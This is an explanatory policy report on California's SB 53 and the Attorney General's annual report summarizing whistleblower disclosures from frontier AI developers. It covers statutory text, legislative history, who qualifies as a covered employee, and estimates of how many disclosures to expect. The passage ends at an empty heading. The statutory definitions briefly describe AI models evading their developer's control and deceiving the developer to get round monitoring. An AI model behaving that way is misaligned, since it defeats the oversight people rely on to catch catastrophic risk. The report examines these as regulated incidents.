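# The California Attorney General's annual report on whistleblower disclosures from frontier AI developers

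## What must the Attorney General report, to whom and by when?

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is a California law on the safety practices of the companies that build the most computationally expensive AI models. It is also known as SB 53, after the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Senator Scott Wiener wrote. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties apply to the companies, but it also requires the state's Attorney General, who enforces the law, to produce a report each year, beginning on 1 January 2027. The report must contain anonymized and aggregated information about what certain employees of AI companies have told the Attorney General's office.

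The statute uses the word "report" for both an employee's communication and the Attorney General's summary of many such communications. Here, "disclosure" means what an employee tells the Attorney General, and "annual report" means the summary the Attorney General sends to the Legislature and the Governor.

### What SB 53 asks of developers

The law uses two thresholds to define whom it covers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a general-purpose model that learns from a broad data set) using more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

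The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

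Large frontier developers have the heaviest duties. Each must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, including the risk from models it uses only internally. This matters for whistleblowers because a large developer that skips a step in its published framework breaks California law, even if no other law requires that step. Large developers must also review their frameworks every year, publish and justify any material change within 30 days, and send the California Office of Emergency Services (OES) summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, by default every three months.

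Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller company's report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

Every frontier developer must also tell OES about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

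- unauthorized access to, or theft or alteration of, a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

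Only the last of these can occur without anyone getting hurt or anything getting damaged.

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead others about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

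A violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the Attorney General can sue to recover it. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a company below the revenue threshold that misleads the public about catastrophic risk breaks the law but cannot be fined under that clause.

A separate chapter of SB 53, in the Labor Code, protects covered employees, roughly the staff whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not stop them from going to the Attorney General, or punish them for it, if they have reasonable cause to believe that their information shows either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act's transparency rules. Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous complaints.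 The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a client alert, lists this as a duty of all frontier developers, but the statute imposes it only on large ones. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover attorney's fees, but the fine is small, at $10,000 per violation according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

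### The text of the duty, clause by clause

The Attorney General's duty takes up three short paragraphs in subdivision (d) of the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*.

The first paragraph sets the date as "Beginning January 1, 2027, and annually thereafter". The state's register of agency reports gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first report, and that is the safer reading. A more lenient reading, that the first report may arrive at any time in 2027, has a little support in the same section, which uses the stricter phrase "on or before" that day when it requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the Act's definitions.

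The Attorney General must produce a report with "anonymized and aggregated information". The Act defines neither adjective. Aggregating ordinarily means giving counts or summaries of several disclosures instead of individual ones, and anonymizing means removing whatever identifies someone. The report must plainly leave out the employee's identity, since a later paragraph expressly protects the employee's confidentiality. No clause deals expressly with the developer's name. "Anonymized" may well cover companies too, and the bill's history suggests that the drafters meant it to, but this is an inference, and the Attorney General will have to settle the point in practice.

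The information must concern disclosures that the office has reviewed "since the preceding report", regardless of when it received them. A disclosure that the office receives in December 2026 but does not review until February 2027 would therefore belong in the second annual report, and one that it never reviews would not belong in any. Under the Act, OES "shall review" the incident reports that developers file, but the Act contains no matching instruction to the Attorney General about disclosures. The first annual report has no predecessor, so it presumably covers reviews since 1 January 2026, when the protections took effect.

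Beyond this, the section doesn't specify what the report must contain. The state's form for reporting a critical safety incident must have fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use of a model was involved. The annual report has no such template, and the section doesn't require a total, a breakdown by type of allegation, or an account of what the office did in response. A single sentence giving the number of disclosures would arguably be enough. The section also makes no exception for years without disclosures, so the Attorney General would presumably still have to report that there were none.

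The second paragraph requires the Attorney General to leave out information that would compromise a frontier developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, the confidentiality of a covered employee, public safety, or the national security of the United States, and anything that federal or state law prohibits. The third requires the Attorney General to send the annual report to the Governor and, in compliance with section 9795 of the Government Code, to the Legislature.

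### Does the annual report have to be public?

The law requires the Attorney General to "produce" and "transmit" the annual report, though people often describe the duty as one to "publish" it. That habit may go back to the Legislature's own paperwork. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, uses "publish" for the Attorney General's yearly summary and mentions an "annual public report". Where the law's drafters wanted publication, they required it explicitly. Developers must "clearly and conspicuously publish" their frameworks and transparency reports on their websites, but the law has no such phrase for the Attorney General.

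The common statement is wrong as a description of SB 53, but it is nearly right in practice because the bill cross-references *Government Code section 9795*, which governs how agencies file reports with the California Legislature.

The agency files the report electronically with the Legislative Counsel, who is the Legislature's lawyer, and with the chief administrative officer of each house (the Senate's secretary and the Assembly's chief clerk). The report must include a summary of no more than one page, which the agency sends directly to every member of the house or houses concerned. Members get the full report only if they ask for it. The secretary or clerk then records receipt of the report in the journal of the house. For example, the California State Assembly's *State and Local Agency Reports* (2025) has an entry dated 3 November 2025 for a Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation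 report on backlogged parole hearings. The entry gives the report's title, the statute that required it and the committee that received it, Public Safety.

Subdivision (d) of section 9795 requires a state agency's report and summary to give a website where anyone can download the report and a telephone number for ordering a paper copy. The agency must also post the report on its own website. The current text of the section, which dates from an amendment that took effect on 30 June 2025, was already in place when SB 53 passed. A member of the public who asks the Legislative Counsel for a copy may be referred to the agency that wrote the report or to the California State Library, which is the final repository.

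Two consequences follow for the annual report, both inferences from the text. The one-page summary will probably matter more than the rest of the document, because it is the only part that reaches every legislator unasked. And the route gives lawmakers no fuller, confidential edition. The list of excluded information applies to the annual report itself, and whatever goes to the Legislature also goes on the website, so a senator who reads it will know what any other reader knows. (The Attorney General has a separate power to forward individual disclosures to the Legislature and other bodies.)

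In section 22757.13, the California Legislature exempted covered employees' disclosures, developers' incident reports and their internal-use risk assessments from the California Public Records Act, the statute under which anyone can request government documents. The state constitution requires the Legislature to justify such limits, and SB 53 ends by explaining that these documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. A journalist can expect to read the annual report but cannot use a records request to obtain the disclosures behind it. It is less clear whether the exemption also covers the Attorney General's office's own working records, such as a log of disclosures by month, because it covers the employee's "report" and does not mention documents that officials derive from it.

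### Where the duty came from

The annual report was a late addition to SB 53, and the argument for it came from a discussion of a different subject. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and more demanding bill by Wiener, and asked Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to advise the state on frontier AI. Their working group finished in June 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight principles and takes no position on any particular bill. The sixth principle lists whistleblower protections and public-facing information sharing among the "key instruments to increase transparency". The seventh recommends adverse event reporting, in which a government agency collects reports of harms and near misses, as in aviation and medicine.

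The working group did not propose a yearly summary of whistleblower disclosures. Its pages on whistleblowers cover who should be protected, for disclosures on what subjects, and through which channels. In the chapter on adverse events, Bommasani and colleagues argued that aggregating incident reports from developers and users helps everyone learn from them, narrows the information gap between companies and government, and lets regulators and industry coordinate their response. They suggested that agencies might share anonymized findings with other companies. They also warned that reporting rates can be low even where reporting is mandatory.

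Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around these ideas. Until July 2025 the bill had dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 9 July his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments that turned it into a transparency bill for the largest developers. That version would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General and required no annual summaries.

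The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a reporting requirement a week later. In its analysis, the committee objected that only the Attorney General would see the incident reports, which could lead decisionmakers to overlook significant risks they could otherwise address. It quoted the working group's passage on aggregating incidents, and Wiener agreed to an amendment requiring the Attorney General to produce one yearly report. The report would cover critical safety incidents, employees' disclosures and summaries of the independent audits that the bill at that point required starting in 2030. According to the analysis, these summaries would not reveal trade secrets, the identity of whoever made a report, or the developer concerned. But the amendment's list of excluded information did not mention the confidentiality of employees, a protection added only in a later version.

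The committee mentioned whistleblowers in the same sentence as incidents, but its reasoning was about incidents and applies only partly to whistleblower disclosures. Developers must report incidents, so a yearly count of them may be fairly complete. Employees choose whether to come forward, so a low count of disclosures could mean that the industry is safe or that employees are afraid to speak. The committee's point about access does apply to disclosures. They are closed to records requests, so without the annual report lawmakers would learn that any existed only if the Attorney General forwarded one or somebody went to the press.

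By September the bill had changed again. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the near-final text dated 11 September, lists the concessions to the bill's opponents. The amendments removed the audits and audit summaries, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They also directed incident reports to OES and replaced the single yearly report with two, one from OES on incidents and one from the Attorney General on disclosures.

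Under the July text, one office would have held both kinds of information and described them in one document. Under the final law, two agencies write separate summaries, starting on the same date, and neither has to compare its material with the other's. If an employee told the Attorney General about an incident that the developer had never reported to OES, neither summary would have to reveal the mismatch.

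### Whether the first report exists yet

The California Legislature's *Government Code section 10242.5* requires the Legislative Counsel to keep a public online list of the reports that agencies owe the Legislature or the Governor, with due dates, filing dates and any links the agencies supply. The entry for the Attorney General's report, the California Office of Legislative Counsel's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists a first due date of 1 January 2027 and then every 1 January up to 2038. In the version of 7 August 2026, the filing date, title and link were blank, as expected before the first deadline. The entry's description is missing some words and contains neither "whistleblower" nor "artificial intelligence", so the section number is the best thing to search for.

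SB 53 sets no end date for the Attorney General's reporting duty, so it will continue until the Legislature repeals it. This is slightly unusual. Under a drafting rule in the California Government Code, the Legislative Counsel limits new reporting duties to four years unless whoever requests the bill or amendment asks for something else.

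## Which disclosures are counted, and which never reach the report?

The annual report counts a disclosure only if a covered employee makes it, it concerns one of the two subjects listed in SB 53's whistleblower chapter, it reaches the Attorney General, and the office reviews it. A serious, accurate and legally protected concern can still fail one of these conditions, so the report will probably count fewer concerns than people in the industry raise, and fewer than the Attorney General hears about.

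### Who is a covered employee?

Section 1107 of the California Labor Code defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It lists no job titles. LawAI, a legal think tank, says the definition could be read narrowly to cover only a company's safety team, or only the members of that team who work on catastrophic risk, or broadly to cover a substantial share of the company's staff.

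The broad reading depends on the Labor Code's own definition of a critical safety incident, which is wider than the one that governs what developers must report to OES. Under the Labor Code, the theft of any foundation model's weights qualifies, even if the model is below the computing threshold and the theft causes only a loss of property. An information security engineer's job is to protect the weights from unauthorized access, so the engineer is in some sense responsible for the risk of such an incident.

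LawAI thinks the language probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way, and that a court may have to settle the question. SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally, which favors the broad reading. But legislators replaced "employee" with a narrower term late in the process, and that change would have almost no effect if the new term covered nearly every engineer. A middle position, in which safety and security staff qualify and most product engineers don't, seems the easiest to defend, but nobody has tested it.

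The Attorney General's office must decide whether the law covers a disclosure each time it considers including one in the annual report. It can't wait for a court to settle the question, because a judge will address it only if an employee sues over retaliation. The office could count disclosures broadly without binding any court on who can sue.

Contractors are the largest of several groups that fall outside the definition on either reading. LawAI notes that AI companies often hire them for safety evaluations, including red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). The San Francisco Public Press reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the industry. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court to treat them as an employee.

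Outside evaluators, which test models on a developer's behalf, are in an even weaker position. Ganz and Koch, who work on AI whistleblowing, write in their opinion article *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that legislators cut the protections for these organizations at the last minute. A nondisclosure agreement can therefore stop an evaluator from taking an ignored warning to the developer's board or a regulator.

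LawAI points out that California's whistleblower law covers only people whose employment contracts fall under California law, so a safety researcher on a London contract may not be covered even if the employer is. It is less clear whether former employees are covered, because the definition uses the present tense and doesn't mention them. William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in February 2024 and described the company's restrictive exit agreements to a US Senate committee that September. His old job would very likely have made him a covered employee, but he spoke after he had left, and to senators, so a similar case today would probably add nothing to the annual report.

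The remaining group is the developers' other employees. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, protects any employee in any industry who tells a government agency about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. SB 53 leaves that protection in place, and it extends to reports of violations of SB 53 itself. Suppose a marketing manager at a large frontier developer tells the Attorney General that the company is lying about its compliance with its frontier AI framework. Section 1102.5 protects her, and the Attorney General can sue the company based on her disclosure. But she isn't a covered employee, so the annual report need not include her disclosure, even if it led to the Act's first lawsuit. SB 53's exemption from public records requests doesn't cover her disclosure either, so the Attorney General's office would need some other legal ground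 to withhold it.

### How the definition narrowed in September 2025

Earlier versions of SB 53 protected more people. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) analyzed in April protected any employee of a developer. By August, the bill protected people who interact with large developers, including employees and contractors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025). The Public Press found that early drafts also covered board members and corporate officers.

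The last amendments added the term "covered employee". The Assembly amended the bill on 2 September and again on 5 September, and the Senate gave its final agreement on 13 September, according to LegiScan's legislative tracking page, *CA SB53* (2025). The Public Press compared the two September texts and found dozens of changed lines that restricted both who could claim protection and what they could disclose.

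Officials have given little explanation for these changes. In its analysis of 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the removal of contractors as a concession, but not the restriction to safety staff, unless a general item about narrower definitions covers it. When the Public Press asked Senator Wiener about the late amendments, he said he could not recall the details, and his office later declined to name the people and organizations involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters that opponents had sent to other committees, many of them objecting to the early whistleblower protections, but withheld any direct communications with Wiener.

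Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, gave the fullest defense of the narrowing. He told the Public Press that if too many people were protected, many more might use the protections unfairly against companies. He said the sponsors wanted to protect the public but also took seriously the companies' wish to protect trade secrets and avoid being dragged into disputes by whistleblowers. LawAI makes a more neutral argument, that the people responsible for critical safety incidents are best placed to judge them, so their disclosures should be better informed.

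The critics include some of the bill's early supporters. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, said the broadest possible scope always best protects whistleblowers and the public. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy had wanted standard protections and complained that the final text covered only certain people in certain parts of a company. The Public Press also compared SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws in aviation, rail and the motor industry, which protect any employee or contractor who discloses a safety hazard. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) similarly complains that the definition leaves out well-qualified people such as consultants and external auditors.

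The trade secrets argument is strongest against disclosure to the press or the public, which SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect for anyone. It is weaker against disclosure to the Attorney General, because covered employees' disclosures are exempt from public records requests and the annual report must leave out trade secrets. Ordinary employees could report legal violations to the office before SB 53 passed, and they still can. The amendments removed their protection for reporting dangers that break no law, and removed contractors' protection altogether. As a side effect, the amendments shrank the group whose disclosures the Attorney General must summarize.

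Gandhi's worry about unfair use is more convincing, because an office with few AI specialists would have to sort through more complaints if more people had a reason to send them. But the definition doesn't stop anyone from contacting the office, so it saves the staff less work than one might expect.

### Which companies' employees can qualify

A covered employee must work for a frontier developer, but SB 53 creates no public register of frontier developers. As of 26 January 2026, LawAI counted only two publicly known ones, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as a large frontier developer.

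LawAI's published count of two developers is better read as a minimum, because it relies on public knowledge of which companies have passed 10^26 computing operations, and a company can pass that threshold without saying so. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is probably a third, and the number of others is unknown. The committee analysis of 11 September calls Anthropic a frontier model developer, and the Public Press describes it as one of the large firms subject to the law, but neither gives a figure for the computing power it used.

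The list of frontier developers should only get longer, because the definition includes anyone who has trained a frontier model. A company stays in the category after it stops training them, and it enters when it begins a large enough training run, even if it hasn't released anything. The "large" category can change every January, because it depends on revenue in the preceding calendar year. LawAI may be wrong to place xAI below the $500 million line, since the Act adds in the revenue of companies under common control. If Elon Musk's control of both xAI and the rocket company SpaceX makes them affiliates, xAI is probably a large frontier developer too.

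SB 53's framework duties apply only to large developers, so an employee of a smaller developer who sees the company ignore its own safety policy may have no violation of the law to disclose, unless the company has also misled people about catastrophic risk.

### What the disclosure must be about

The two subjects listed in section 1107.1 of the Labor Code are a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk and a violation of the Act's transparency rules. A disclosure about either requires reasonable cause.

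LawAI observes that the definition of catastrophic risk excludes a risk of 49 deaths and may exclude a risk of hundreds of deaths through separate events at different times. A model that helps a human hacker carry out a cyberattack of any size doesn't meet the definition's test for cyberattacks. The Labor Code is wider than the rest of SB 53 in that the danger can come from any foundation model a frontier developer has built, including one below the computing threshold.

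Under SB 53, a covered employee can disclose a danger before anyone gets hurt, and can disclose a broken transparency rule even when there is no danger. The Public Press therefore goes too far in reporting that the law protects employees only after harm has occurred, except where they predict a catastrophe. The list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, determines who is a covered employee, not what that employee may disclose. Rosenberg's objection that a whistleblower would need a crystal ball, and would have to prove how much damage a risk would cause, also overstates the standard, which is reasonable cause to believe. LawAI argues more carefully that the threshold is high and hard to calculate for a new technology, so employees who are unsure whether they meet it may stay silent.

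The reasonable cause standard also makes it unclear which disclosures to count. A disclosure "made pursuant to" the whistleblower chapter could be any in which a covered employee alleges a listed danger or violation, or only one in which the employee had reasonable cause. The annual report would count every such allegation under the first reading, but only those the office thought reasonable under the second, which would give a smaller and more informative number. SB 53 doesn't settle which reading applies, so readers will need to know which one the office used.

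Breaching the whistleblower chapter does not violate the transparency rules. A developer that fires a safety researcher for contacting the Attorney General, or never sets up the anonymous internal process it owes its staff, breaks the Labor Code, but a disclosure about that alone fits neither subject. The researcher can sue, but the annual report could give an accurate count of disclosures and still leave out every complaint of retaliation.

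Most other AI harms also fall outside the annual report. In January 2026 the California Attorney General demanded that xAI stop the creation and distribution of nonconsensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). An xAI employee who knew about the problem could report it to the Attorney General, and section 1102.5 would protect a disclosure of illegal conduct. But the images pose no catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, so the disclosure would not belong in the annual report unless it also showed a violation of the transparency rules.

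An employee's disclosure may be the only way the state learns of a risk that does fall in the danger category. Ganz and Koch point out that a developer has no duty to report the specifics of a catastrophic risk from a model it has released until harm has occurred. The risk summaries that large developers publish may omit the details, and a company has no obligation to update them when it discovers a new risk.

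### Who receives the disclosure

Outside the company, SB 53 protects a covered employee who goes to the Attorney General or to a federal authority. Inside it, the law protects disclosures to the employee's superiors and to any covered colleague who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. Luskin finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means the California or the U.S. Attorney General. The context strongly suggests California's, since the same section lets employees use the state Attorney General's hotline and mentions federal authorities separately.

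Disclosures inside the company will probably make up most of what the annual report misses. A large frontier developer's anonymous internal process must give covered employees monthly updates on the investigation. The company must also share the disclosures and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone a disclosure accuses. A board may therefore receive safety concerns four times a year that never reach the state. SB 53 doesn't even require developers to tell the Attorney General how many internal disclosures they received.

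Federal bodies have no duty to pass anything to California either. The Act doesn't define "federal authority", and both LawAI and Luskin doubt that the term includes members of Congress.

It is stranger that SB 53 leaves OES off its list of recipients for whistleblowers, since OES must run a channel for critical safety incidents that is open to the public as well as to developers. An employee who goes to OES therefore has to rely on section 1102.5, which covers only violations of law. OES may also choose whether to review what members of the public send it. An employee's account of an incident could therefore end up in the OES summary, in the Attorney General's if OES forwarded it, or in neither. The OES summary doesn't cover dangers that haven't yet produced an incident.

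The annual report covers disclosures that the Attorney General has reviewed, and the text doesn't say that the office must have been the first to receive them. This wording suggests that if a covered employee told a federal agency about a danger and the agency forwarded the file to the Attorney General, the office could review and count it.

Some employees may prefer a recipient outside California. Ganz and Koch note that the European Union's AI Office has opened a whistleblowing channel, and that American insiders might use it if no expert alternative exists at home. They cite a survey of frontier company employees by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, in which every respondent had little or no confidence that government would understand their concerns and act on them. This lack of confidence is a plausible reason to choose another recipient, but the survey is weak evidence about the industry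 as a whole because Koch founded the initiative and the article doesn't give the number of respondents.

### What counts as a review

SB 53 lets covered employees use the whistleblower hotline that section 1102.7 of the Labor Code already requires the Attorney General to maintain, and it doesn't require a dedicated channel. The California Department of Industrial Relations advertises the same number in its notice to employees in every industry. Employees can presumably also write to the office, since the protection doesn't depend on how they report.

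Section 1102.7, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, requires the Attorney General to refer hotline calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. During the initial review, the Attorney General or that authority must keep the information confidential, including the names of the caller and the employer.

The Attorney General's office is the appropriate authority for a violation of SB 53's transparency rules because only it can sue for the penalty, so it should keep and review a call about one. The appropriate authority is much less clear for a danger that breaks no rule. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene without a legal violation, that OES has no clear power to make companies change their behavior, and that no federal body has established jurisdiction over such risks. The Attorney General's office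 might refer the call to OES or a federal agency, or keep it.

Whether a referred call counts as "reviewed by the Attorney General" depends on how much work a review involves. The hotline section gives some support for counting referred calls, since it recognizes an initial review that the Attorney General may carry out, and somebody in the office has to read or hear a complaint to decide where it goes. But the same section sends calls elsewhere *for* review, which suggests that the receiving agency does the reviewing. Counting referred calls better fits the annual report's purpose. If they were excluded, the dangers that fit no agency's remit would be the most likely to go unreported, and section 1102.7 doesn't require the receiving agency to tell the Attorney General what it found.

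When a caller is anonymous, the office must decide whether they are a covered employee, and it can't ask the company without the risk of exposing the caller. Someone who knows the details of an unpublished safety test is probably an insider, but could be a contractor on the same team rather than a covered employee.

A caller who had received a written notice of their rights could offer that as one piece of evidence that they are a covered employee. Developers must notify covered employees of their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by sending each of them a written notice every year and making sure that they acknowledge it. A company that sends written notices has to decide whom it regards as covered. The notice wouldn't settle whether the caller is legally covered, since a company might draw its list too narrowly, and an anonymous caller could hardly send in a copy with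 their name on it. A company that puts up a poster may have no list at all.

The office will probably have to take some callers at their word, leave them out of the count, or count them separately as unconfirmed. SB 53 permits any of these.

### Who does the reviewing

The California Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, told legislators early on that it could not implement the bill without more staff and funding. According to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations, the department expected to need eight positions in its Consumer Protection Section for attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. It estimated the cost, including outside consultants, at about $1.1 million in the 2025–26 fiscal year and $2 million a year after that.

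The governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 included almost exactly that. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026) lists eight positions and $2.2 million for the department's work on SB 53, falling to $2.1 million in later years, and two positions and $618,000 for OES. The committee's staff recommended on 5 March 2026 that legislators postpone a decision on the item. The 2026–27 budget starts in July 2026, six months after employees gained the right to make disclosures and six months before the first annual report is due.

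Eight people is a small team in a department with 6,093 proposed positions (California Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026), about one in 760. Besides reviewing disclosures, they would have to investigate developers and bring any lawsuits. But the department made its estimate when the bill also required it to receive developers' incident reports. That task went to OES and the proposed number of positions stayed at eight, so each disclosure may get more attention than originally planned.

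Technical knowledge may be scarcer than staff time. Ganz and Koch wrote after the law passed that California's government had hardly any AI expertise, though the Attorney General's office had announced that it was hiring an AI expert. In February 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that he was building an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program" (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). His examples were sexual images from xAI's chatbot and chatbots that have sexually explicit conversations with young people or tell them how to commit suicide. These are matters of consumer protection and child safety. Judging whether a model has deceived its developer's monitoring system takes different knowledge, and Bonta's remarks don't show whether the program has it.

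The program also had no law requiring it at that point, though Reuters noted that the Legislature was considering one. SB 69, a bill of that kind, would have required the office to set up a dedicated AI team and hire or train legal and technical staff, but a committee held it on 29 August 2025 (CalMatters, *SB 69*, 2025). Without such a law, a later Attorney General could shrink the program. Because the annual report covers only what the office has reviewed, a staff shortage would lower the count, and SB 53 doesn't require the office to disclose a backlog.

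### Twelve concerns, followed through

To see how the conditions combine, suppose that twelve people at or around frontier developers raise a concern during 2026. The mix of cases is invented to illustrate each condition and is not a forecast.

Nine of them go to the Attorney General:

- a safety researcher, who writes that her company skipped a test its framework requires;
- another safety researcher, who calls the hotline anonymously about a model that evades control, a call the office refers to another agency;
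- a security engineer, who says that the protection of model weights falls short of the framework;
- a contractor on a red team, who describes a danger;
- an outside evaluator, who describes the same danger;
- a marketing manager, who says that a public statement about the framework is false;
- a safety employee, who objects to a chatbot's sexual conversations with minors;
- a safety employee, who describes a risk that could seriously injure 40 people and breaks no transparency rule;
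- a safety employee, whose disclosure arrives in December and gets its review in February 2027.

The other three are safety employees with qualifying concerns. One tells a manager, one tells a federal agency, and one tells OES, and none of the recipients passes the concern on.

The generous reading below uses the broad definition of "covered employee" and treats a referral as a review. The strict reading uses the narrow definition and does not count referred calls.

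| Condition | Who drops out | Left on the generous reading | Left on the strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Contractor, evaluator, marketing manager; on the strict reading also the security engineer | 9 | 8 |
| Listed subject | The employees worried about minors and about 40 injuries | 7 | 6 |
| Reaches the Attorney General | Those who told a manager, a federal agency or OES | 4 | 3 |
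| Reviewed in time | The December disclosure; on the strict reading also the referred call | 3 | 1 |

The first annual report would cover one disclosure on the strict reading and three on the generous one, although the office had heard from nine people. Even the generous reading would leave out six of the nine, including the marketing manager, whose information could support a lawsuit. If the office switched from the strict reading to the generous one between two annual reports, the count would triple even if the twelve concerns stayed the same.

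## How many disclosures should be expected?

A rough calculation gives about one qualifying disclosure a year, with a plausible range from almost none to about nine. The protections only took effect in January 2026, and the state has published no count to check this against. Several of the values used in the calculation are judgments that others could reasonably make differently.

The expected number of disclosures can be estimated by multiplying four numbers: the number of covered employees, the share who see something in a given year that SB 53 lets them disclose, the share of those who tell anyone, and the share of those who go to the Attorney General. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 covered employees and the shares are 10%, 50% and 5%. Then 100 people see something, 50 of them tell someone, and 2.5 of them go to the Attorney General. Halving any one of the four numbers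 halves the result.

The first two numbers already reflect the limits on who counts and which subjects count. The calculation assumes that the office reviews every disclosure in time, so the count in the annual report could be a little lower.

### How many covered employees are there?

Nobody publishes a count of the employees the law covers, and its unclear definition would make one hard to produce. The nearest figures are for researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, estimates that top AI companies have on the order of 5,000 researchers. It cites the 470 contributors listed in OpenAI's GPT-5 announcement and the 1,135 listed in Google's Gemini 1.5 report. Most of these people don't work on safety and some work outside California, but a count of researchers may also miss security engineers,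 whom a broad reading of the law would include.

Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin nonprofit that supports AI insiders, made a similar guess in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He thought a few thousand people worldwide were close enough to the most serious problems to see them in full. The host, Nathan Labenz, suggested hundreds or perhaps low thousands.

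Safety teams can be much smaller. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI and Tech Whistleblowers Stories*, xAI's safety organization had two or three people for most of 2025. If the law covers only specialists in catastrophic risk, frontier developers might have a few hundred covered employees in total. A range of 250 to 4,000 seems fair, with 1,000 as a middle value.

### How many see something reportable?

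Surveys of the general workforce give a ceiling. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Risk of Non Compliance* (2023), a global median of 65% of employees said they had observed at least one act of misconduct in the previous 12 months. But the survey defines misconduct as any violation of the law or of workplace standards, and most of it would be unrelated to catastrophic risk.

A single serious type of misconduct makes a better comparison. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Business Ethics Survey 2023* (2023) found that 12% of employees worldwide had observed corruption involving a public official. SB 53 violations could be rarer, since the law is new and has few relevant rules. But covered employees could also see violations more often, because their job is to look for these problems and their employers have made many detailed promises in their frontier AI frameworks.

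Koch said in the interview that one frontier company had no working monitoring for three to four weeks after a major release. If a large developer had promised such monitoring in its framework, a gap like this would be a violation that any covered employee could disclose.

Some people will see a problem without recognizing it as reportable. According to Koch, roughly half of the frontier company staff who responded to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey had low confidence in their ability to judge risks. To allow for this, the middle value is 6%, half the corruption figure, with a range of 2% to 18%. This is the weakest of the four numbers because nobody has measured anything close to it.

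### How many of those tell anybody?

The best evidence is for the share of employees who report the misconduct they observe. The 2023 global survey found that 72% did, four percentage points more than in 2020. American figures are a little lower. *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* (Ethics Resource Center, 2012) gives rates of 53% to 65% from six national surveys between 2000 and 2011, and the *Global Workplace Survey* (Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2018) found 69%.

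All of these figures rely on employees' own accounts, and people may prefer to remember that they spoke up. The figures also count employees who told only a supervisor, which is a much smaller step than contacting the state.

AI companies may do worse than average. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses why staff might withhold information from outside reviewers, and cites research showing that groups behave more dishonestly when they share a reward. At a frontier developer, that reward could be a model launch or a rise in the company's value. A range of 50% to 72%, with a central estimate of 60%, covers most of the survey results and allows some room for this effect.

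### How many go to the Attorney General?

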